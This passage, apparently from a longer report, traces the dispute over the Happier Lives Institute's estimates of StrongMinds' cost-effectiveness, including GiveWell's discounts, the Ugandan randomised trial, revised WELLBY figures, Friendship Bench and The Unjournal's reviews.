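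GiveWell chose its 15% spillover after reading Snowden's critique and looking at correlations between relatives' wellbeing, which ranged from 5% to 60%. Those correlations may overstate the spillover, since relatives share genes and misfortunes. McGuire stood by his higher estimate, though he had himself found a figure of 20%, not far from GiveWell's. He accepted that GiveWell might be right about household size. A Ugandan survey had found an average of 4.8 people in rural households, about one fewer than HLI had assumed.

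The conversion to life satisfaction accounted for roughly as much of the gap as spillovers did. GiveWell took off 10% because relief from depression may not raise life satisfaction by an equal amount. It took off another 20% because it expected depressed women's life satisfaction scores to be bunched at the low end, so that one standard deviation would cover fewer points. McGuire checked four surveys and found that scores were, if anything, 4% more spread out among depressed people, which counts against the 20% discount. He still allowed a discount of up to 15% for the conversion overall, partly because trials that recruit only depressed people may overstate effects measured in standard deviations.

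HLI had cited experiments on social desirability bias in which interviewers hinted at the answer they wanted, and this had little effect on the replies. GiveWell doubted that such hints could reproduce the effect of weeks in a therapy group. A woman might want to repay a kind group leader by reporting that the therapy had worked, whatever the interviewer hinted. McGuire replied that people who receive cash also know they have been helped, so the bias should affect both sides of the comparison. He allowed up to 5% for this bias. His argument applies better to the comparison with cash than to the comparison with bednets, whose main benefit is fewer deaths.

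GiveWell based its 25% discount for scale on its general experience that programmes get worse as they grow. StrongMinds used fewer sessions and slightly less training than the 2003 trial. Thurman and colleagues had found no effect in their South African trial after a rapid expansion, which they suggested as one explanation. McGuire accepted a discount of up to 20%, but asked what evidence supported 25% in particular. He and GiveWell were close on publication bias, for which he thought a correction of 10% to 25% was plausible.

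GiveWell and McGuire disagreed more sharply about how long the benefits last. GiveWell doubted that four to eight weeks of group sessions could help for years, and knew of no study in a poor country that had followed group interpersonal therapy for more than 15 months. McGuire pointed to two long-term studies of other talking therapies, in which the benefits had lasted longer than HLI's general model predicted. In one of them, about 200 forecasters had underestimated the effect after four and a half years by nearly a third. He also noted that 78% of StrongMinds' groups were still meeting six months after the programme ended. He suspected double counting, because GiveWell had used the same worry about quality at scale to cut both the size of the effect and its duration. The double-counting objection is a good one against part of the discount, but the two long-term studies did not test group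 interpersonal therapy.

Applying all of McGuire's concessions at their upper limits, with the smaller household size and a further 25% discount for publication bias, reduces HLI's estimate from 10.5 WELLBYs per woman to about 4.4. At GiveWell's figure of $105 per woman, that is about 42 WELLBYs per $1,000, or five times as many as cash transfers. The cost may have been lower, since StrongMinds reported $74 per person for 2022.

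GiveWell also thought that HLI's original results failed some simple plausibility checks. The results implied that treating 19 women was as valuable as preventing the death of a child under five, and that a course of therapy was worth about 80% of an extra year of life to the woman herself. They also put the value of one woman's treatment at 13 WELLBYs, nearly twice the 7 that HLI assigned to the grief a family avoids when bednets prevent a death. GiveWell admitted that it did not know how much weight such intuitions deserved. The grief comparison depends heavily on spillovers, which supply most of the 13 WELLBYs. The comparison with a year of life is harder for HLI to dismiss because it does not depend heavily on them.

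### The fundraising thread

In July 2023 the Happier Lives Institute (HLI) asked forum readers for at least $205,000 to cover its next 12 months. HLI estimated that it had moved about $250,000 to StrongMinds in the previous giving season. Lewis replied that this money was a preventable misallocation and should count against HLI. He expected the unpublished trial by Baird and Özler to show that StrongMinds was between ineffective and twice as good as cash, and promised HLI $5,000 if the trial found an effect above 0.4 SD.

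Lewis's new evidence concerned trial registration, in which researchers publicly record their plans, usually before they begin. This makes unwelcome results harder to hide or reshape. Among HLI's trials, the unregistered ones had an average effect of about 1.4 SD, compared with about 0.3 SD for the registered ones. Registration status explained three-quarters of the variation between trials. HLI had recorded it in its spreadsheet but had not used it in the published analysis. Registration may partly stand in for other differences between trials, but the gap hardly shrank when Lewis tested other explanations.

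As far as he could tell, the 2003 Ugandan trial and both of StrongMinds' studies were unregistered. He objected particularly to the 13% weight on StrongMinds' own randomised trial, because no other study had more weight and HLI had not yet read the full results. He also found that HLI had reported 31 participants and an effect of 1.79 SD for the 2007 trial in Uganda, which actually had 314 participants and an effect of about 0.5 SD. Because that trial had only 3% of the weight, correcting its effect lowers the 0.88 by only about 0.04.

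Lewis thought HLI's mistakes consistently favoured StrongMinds, whereas honest accidents should not favour one side. Plant replied for HLI that researchers fix the errors they notice before publishing, so outsiders will always find the ones that remain. This does not explain why the errors would favour StrongMinds. Not all of them did, since HLI's outdated cost figure of $170 had made StrongMinds look worse.

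Lewis and Plant also drew opposite conclusions from the calculator, which put StrongMinds at about 6 times as cost-effective as cash transfers even with an effect of 0.4 SD for every source. Lewis took this as evidence that HLI had built its conclusion into the model. Plant thought it should give donors confidence, because therapy cost about $150 per person and a cash transfer about $1,100, so therapy could have a much smaller effect and still be more cost-effective. The cost difference is real and important, but it doesn't justify a model that favours StrongMinds even when the pooled trials show no benefit from therapy.

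Another commenter, Jason, complained that HLI's page for donors still gave the figure of 77, more than four months after Snowden had found the sign error. For donors who accepted deprivationism, StrongMinds and bednets tied at a neutral point of about 0.7 before the correction and 1.6 after it, a large enough difference to change some people's choice. Plant said HLI had been waiting to update the whole page at once and promised to correct the number within a week.

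A British doctor training in psychiatry, who posted as LondonGal and disclosed that she was Lewis's younger sister, criticised HLI's choice of trials. HLI had not clearly stated which patients, treatments or comparisons qualified. One programme it counted as therapy offered peer support to women newly diagnosed with HIV and encouraged them to take their medication. In another trial, some women in the comparison group could receive brief psychological treatment as part of their normal care. In a study of torture survivors in Iraq, HLI had used the depression and anxiety scores but not the trauma scale, which was the main outcome.

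She also questioned the argument about publication bias. A search as quick as HLI's tends to turn up well-known papers with striking results, so the lopsided funnel plot might reflect how HLI had collected its trials. The average would be no more trustworthy, but HLI could fix the problem with a systematic search. She advised HLI to withdraw the cost-effectiveness analysis and have outside experts review a new plan. She later said that nobody at HLI had replied.

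Plant published a list of HLI's mistakes. HLI had first left out household spillovers and then made errors in estimating them. It had been overconfident in its 2022 appeal to donors and had not explained clearly how it used StrongMinds' own studies. He said HLI would redo the analysis and submit it to a journal.

Lerner defended HLI's work as useful and its staff as open to correction. He also gave a new Founders Pledge estimate, which still put StrongMinds at 5 to 6 times cash before subjective discounts but at only 1 to 2 times after them. Jason pointed out that none of the evaluators Giving What We Can relied on now rated StrongMinds above GiveWell's estimate of 2.3 times cash. He asked Giving What We Can to remove the "top-rated" label, which was still on its site.

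## The Ugandan trial and the revised estimates, November 2023 to 2026

The Ugandan trial's results were far below the 0.4 SD at which Gregory Lewis had promised HLI $5,000. HLI estimated an effect of about 0.1 SD at the end of therapy.

*Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda* (Baird, Ozler and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reported on a trial with 1,919 girls aged 13 to 19 in and around Kampala. StrongMinds ran the programme with BRAC, a development charity whose clubs give girls a safe place to meet and learn job skills. The researchers screened girls living within 500 metres of 106 clubs and recruited those who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. They then randomly assigned 36 clubs to continue as before, 35 to offer 14 weekly sessions of group interpersonal therapy, and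 35 to offer the same sessions followed by a surprise payment of $69. The young women who ran the clubs led the therapy groups after six days of training.

Just after therapy ended, 25.6% of girls in the comparison clubs had minimal depression, meaning a score of 4 or less. The share was 3.1 percentage points higher in the clubs with therapy, a difference that could be due to chance. A year later, the share was 18.4% in the comparison clubs and 5.4 points higher in the therapy clubs, a statistically significant difference. This proportional gain of nearly 30% makes the benefit look larger than it was, because most of the improvement was among girls close to the cutoff. Average scores improved by less than 0.1 SD, and therapy did not reduce moderate or severe depression. The benefit had gone by the last survey, which Baird and colleagues call the 24-month follow-up. J-PAL, a network of researchers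 who run randomised trials, dates that survey to about thirty months in its summary, *The Impact of Group-based Therapy and Cash Transfers*.

Adding cash to the therapy worsened the results. After a year, girls who got both were about 10 percentage points less likely to have minimal depression than girls who got therapy alone, and at the last survey they were about 7 points less likely. The money arrived in March 2020, just before Uganda locked down. Of the girls who received it, 81% felt they had to give some to family or friends, and some who had hoped to start a business bought food for their household instead. Baird and colleagues suggest that this frustrated the girls. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Because no club offered cash alone, the trial does not show what effect the money would have had without therapy.

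Therapy cost about $48 per girl invited and $88 per girl who attended. The researchers estimated that averting one case of depression for a year cost $916. After adjusting for local prices, they estimated the cost per DALY at nearly eight times Uganda's GDP per person. By a common rule of thumb, a health programme is cost-effective at one to three times GDP per person.

### How much weight the trial deserves

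In November 2024 the Happier Lives Institute combined the trial with two other sources of evidence on StrongMinds. The effects below include the benefit to the client's family.

| Evidence | WELLBYs per person treated | Weight | WELLBYs per $1,000 on this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 trials of therapy in low- and middle-income countries | 2.28 | 64% | 51 |
| StrongMinds' own before-and-after scores | 1.68 | 16% | 38 |
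| The Ugandan trial | 0.31 | 20% | 7 |
| Weighted average | 1.80 | | 40 |

On the Ugandan trial alone, StrongMinds would be slightly less cost-effective than cash transfers, which HLI now put at 7.55 WELLBYs per $1,000.

HLI gave the trial a weight of only 20% because it thought the programme had little in common with StrongMinds' current work. StrongMinds had never used youth mentors, delivered therapy through a partner or treated girls who were out of school. Adults now make up 82% of its clients, and new group leaders train for at least twelve sessions before leading alone. StrongMinds has also replaced the youth mentors with teachers and community health workers. These are good reasons to expect better results today. The use of a partner is a weaker reason to discount the trial, because partners now treat 78% of StrongMinds' clients. Most of those partners are government health workers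 and teachers, and a minority are charities like BRAC.

HLI also pointed to low attendance, but this explains little of the poor result. In the trial, 44% of the girls never came to a session, compared with 4% of the people referred to StrongMinds' groups. HLI estimated the effect at 0.15 WELLBYs per girl overall and only 0.21 for girls who attended, before any allowance for families. StrongMinds also told HLI that weekend sessions had limited its oversight of the mentors, but Baird and colleagues describe scheduled and surprise visits, weekly debriefings and a refresher course halfway through.

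The pandemic may well have shortened the benefits, but it cannot be the reason they were small to begin with, because the first follow-up finished in February 2020.

HLI's remaining argument relies on StrongMinds' own data. Clients' PHQ-9 scores fell by 13 points on average in 2023, while depression scores in the trial's therapy groups fell by about 5. HLI took this difference as a sign that the trial had tested a failed version of the programme, though it acknowledged that StrongMinds' figures might be inflated. Simon_M had objected to the same 13-point figure in 2022. An outside agency has since surveyed 792 clients and found a similar fall, which is some reassurance about the record-keeping, but the survey also had no comparison group.

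The case for a higher weight is that this was the only randomised test of StrongMinds' method. HLI had treated another StrongMinds study as a randomised trial in 2021, but in its 2024 appendix it described the StrongMinds studies it had used in 2021 as non-randomised. The trial was also large, and the researchers had registered their plans.

HLI first set the weights by statistical precision, which gave the Ugandan trial 17.5%. Four HLI researchers then adjusted the weights by judgement. Precision alone can mislead because 84 trials can estimate the average effect of therapy precisely and still be a poor guide to any one programme. The average starting effect was 0.59 SD, but the trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from about −0.2 to 1.3 SD. HLI considered using this wider range to set the weights but rejected it as inappropriate, and said it would change the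 results little.

If the trial received half the weight and the other sources shared the rest in their present proportions, the estimate for StrongMinds would fall to about 28 WELLBYs per $1,000, still 3.7 times the figure for cash transfers. A donor would have to ignore nearly all the other evidence to rate StrongMinds and cash transfers equally.

### How long therapy helps

The fading effect in Uganda matters beyond that trial because HLI's estimates have always depended on benefits that last for years. The evidence on whether they last that long is mixed.

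The Pakistani mothers whom Baranov and colleagues followed for seven years also had more control over money and invested more in their children. But Bhat and colleagues and another team found that cheaper versions of the same programme, led by other local women, had no effect on depression after three to four years. Bhat and colleagues did find that a different treatment in Goa, India, which encouraged depressed patients to become more active, still reduced depression after five years.

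Haushofer and colleagues found no effect from therapy in the Kenyan trial. According to Baird and colleagues, a large cash transfer in the same trial improved people's mental health and finances in the short run. Giving people both was no better than giving them cash alone. This is evidence against the claim that therapy beats cash, but the therapy was brief and the trial did not select households for depression. A later follow-up found no lasting benefit from the transfers, and lower wellbeing among neighbours who had received none.

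Haushofer's team suggested that the benefits of therapy last when it is intensive and has specific goals. The Pakistani programme fits that description, but StrongMinds has made its therapy less intensive by cutting the course from 12 sessions to six.

Four very late results had a large influence on HLI's model. The total benefit was 1.15 SD-years without them and 2.40 with them. HLI used the midpoint, which meant multiplying the lower figure by 1.54. Few other choices affect the estimate of StrongMinds' cost-effectiveness as much. Dropping the late results would reduce it from 40 to 29 WELLBYs per $1,000, and including them fully would raise it to 58.

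### From 62 to 40

The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) published a new analysis in November 2023, an update in August 2024 and a fuller update in November 2024. HLI lists the main changes for StrongMinds, and the last row is each estimate multiplied by the cost per person.

| | 2022, sign error corrected | November 2023 | August 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 62 | 30 | 47 | 40 |
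| Cost per person | $170 | $63 | $43 | $45 |
| Household spillover | 38% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Publication-bias discount | 11% | 36% | 29% | 31% |
| Weight on the Ugandan trial | – | 16% | 25% | 20% |
| WELLBYs per person treated | 10.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The headline figures have varied widely, but the estimated benefit per person fell once, by more than four-fifths, and has changed little since. In November 2023 HLI had seen only a preliminary table of the Ugandan results and lacked permission to use it, so it substituted a low placeholder value.

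This time HLI searched the literature systematically. It found 127 programmes tested in randomised trials, then dropped 34 with a high risk of bias and nine more whose results were all implausibly large (above 2 SD). It also corrected for Iranian studies, which made up 23% of the sample and reported unusually large effects for no clear reason. To correct for publication bias, it averaged several methods. Most of them kept between 38% and 99% of the original effect, and the average was 69%.

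For StrongMinds, the calculation from the 84 remaining trials runs as follows:

- Therapy starts with an effect of 0.59 SD, which shrinks by 0.17 SD a year and disappears after about three and a half years. This adds up to 1.02 SD-years, or about 2.05 WELLBYs at 2 life satisfaction points per SD.
- HLI multiplies by 1.54 for the late follow-ups, by 0.69 for publication bias and by 0.92 because trials that recruit only distressed people overstate effects in SDs. That leaves 2.0 WELLBYs.
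- It multiplies by 0.79 because lay people lead StrongMinds' therapy in groups, and by 0.90 because clients attend fewer sessions than the trials planned. That leaves 1.4 WELLBYs for the client.
- Each other member of the household gains 16% as much, which brings the total to about 2.3.

The 16% is a compromise. Half the team favoured 12%, the average from the two best studies, and half favoured 21%, from an analysis that estimated effects on spouses, parents and children separately. HLI rated this evidence "very low" in quality. Benefits to family members still make up 38% of the estimated total, compared with about 70% in the 2022 calculation.

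HLI's final estimate of 1.8 WELLBYs per person is the same as GiveWell's in March 2023. HLI replied at the time that the evidence clearly supported only a small part of GiveWell's 83% discount, but its own estimate has since fallen by 83%. The Ugandan trial explains only a little of this fall, since HLI's other two sources would average about 2.2 WELLBYs without it. GiveWell relied heavily on judgement and HLI did far more work to justify its adjustments, but GiveWell's guess about the benefit per person held up well.

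The remaining gap comes from cost. At GiveWell's $105 per person, 1.8 WELLBYs each makes 17 per $1,000. At HLI's $45 it makes 40.

### What the $45 covers

StrongMinds spent $9.8 million in 2023 and counted 239,672 people who attended at least one session, which is $41 per person. HLI raised this to $44.56 to account for clients whom partners would have treated without StrongMinds' help. The cost-effectiveness estimate would be 44 WELLBYs per $1,000 without this adjustment and 34 with a stricter one.

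This adjustment accounts for who deserves credit for the treatment, but it does not add the cost of the partners' own time. The $9.8 million is StrongMinds' spending, so it excludes the existing salary of a government health worker who runs a group. A donor may reasonably leave out that salary, since the donor does not pay it. But if the health worker would otherwise have been vaccinating children, society loses those vaccinations, and the $45 figure does not include that loss.

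StrongMinds was still spending $122 per person in 2021. Its costs have fallen as it has handed most delivery to partners and shortened the course over the years. It told HLI that a randomised comparison of six and eight sessions had shown little loss of benefit, but it had not published the results when HLI wrote. HLI's own review found no clear relationship between the number of sessions and the effect, which is somewhat reassuring, although the Ugandan trials of the method used 14 and 16 sessions.

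### Friendship Bench

HLI now also recommends Friendship Bench, a Zimbabwean charity. Lay counsellors, known as grandmothers, meet clients one to one and help them choose a problem and plan how to solve it. HLI estimates the benefit at 0.80 WELLBYs per client, less than half its estimate for StrongMinds. But treatment costs $16.50 per client, so HLI estimates that $1,000 produces 49 WELLBYs, 6.4 times as many as cash transfers.

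Clients can have six sessions, and on average they attend 1.12. In the trials of Friendship Bench, attendance was closer to five. HLI assumed that the first session helps most and each later one adds less, and used a logarithm to scale the benefit. For evidence from the general trials, which planned 7.18 sessions on average, the multiplier is:

ln(1.12 + 1) ÷ ln(7.18 + 1) = 0.36

HLI credits a little over one session with 36% of the benefit of a full course. If every session were worth the same, the multiplier would be 0.16 and the overall estimate would drop to 23 WELLBYs per $1,000. With no discount for attendance, the estimate would be 129. HLI defends its intermediate figure by noting that the first session takes clients through a whole problem-solving cycle, and that researchers have found benefits from single-session therapies elsewhere, but those therapies were designed to last one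 session. Friendship Bench says some clients stop because they feel better, while others cannot afford the transport.

The charity's own data, from clients who received the programme as it actually runs, give the lowest estimate, 14 WELLBYs per $1,000. Only 20% of the clients it tried to survey replied, so HLI gave this source 13% of the weight. It gave another 37% to four randomised trials of Friendship Bench. HLI rated two of them as having a high risk of bias, which would have excluded them from its general review, but kept them because they were highly relevant. In the most important one, more people in the comparison group had sought other treatment, which would tend to hide the benefit of therapy. Without the two high-risk trials, the overall estimate falls to 37 WELLBYs per $1,000.

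HLI argues that no consistent way of favouring one kind of evidence makes both charities look poor. Favouring trials hurts StrongMinds, because of the Ugandan result, but helps Friendship Bench, while favouring client data does the opposite. This holds for the evidence as HLI classifies it, but a stricter donor might count only trials of each charity's own method and leave out those with a high risk of bias. That donor would estimate 7 WELLBYs per $1,000 for StrongMinds, about the same as cash, and 15 for Friendship Bench, about twice as good as cash.

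### The Unjournal's reviews

In 2025 The Unjournal, which commissions public peer reviews, published two anonymous evaluations of HLI's report. Both were favourable overall, but both reviewers worried about how many decisions HLI had made in producing it. The first reviewer thought each choice was justifiable and most were cautious, but said a different, equally justifiable set of choices might rank the charities differently. This reviewer wanted HLI to write down fixed rules and apply them to every charity. HLI agreed that this would be better and said its methods were still developing.

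The first reviewer also asked why HLI gave the Ugandan trial its own weight if it was so unlike StrongMinds' programme. If HLI had grouped it with the other trials, its weight would have been about 3% and the estimate would have been close to 51.

The second reviewer questioned the 2 SD cutoff for outliers. The Happier Lives Institute's *public response to The Unjournal's evaluation of our psychotherapy report* (2025) replies that HLI had published the results under other cutoffs and that excluding outliers was the cautious choice. Including them would raise the estimate for StrongMinds only from 40 to 42, because the correction for publication bias would become much stronger.

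This reviewer's more serious criticism was that HLI's estimates are generally too high. HLI's chapter for the *World Happiness Report* compiled WELLBY estimates from four evaluators, including HLI. Across 19 estimates, the reviewer found that HLI's were higher by about 25 WELLBYs per $1,000, after adjusting for the depth of each analysis. HLI replied that it looks for the best charities in poor countries, while the other evaluators mostly assess charities in rich countries, where costs are higher. The other evaluators also apply fewer discounts. When HLI adjusted for whether a charity worked in a rich country, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

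That is a good answer to the regression, which cannot show whether an evaluator is optimistic or chooses cheaper programmes. HLI added that a fair test would need several evaluations of the same charity, which the chapter lacked. But GiveWell and HLI had both evaluated StrongMinds in WELLBYs, and HLI's estimate had been far higher until it revised its work. One case cannot establish a general bias, but it is better evidence than the regression.

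In July 2025 the Happier Lives Institute still estimated that StrongMinds produced 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, and called it one of the most cost-effective charities it had evaluated in depth. StrongMinds was trying at the time to raise $1 million for a new randomised trial, in addition to its general fundraising target of $10 million for the year. The institute has said it would lower its estimate if a trial of similar size that more closely matched the current programme found effects as small as those in the Kampala trial.
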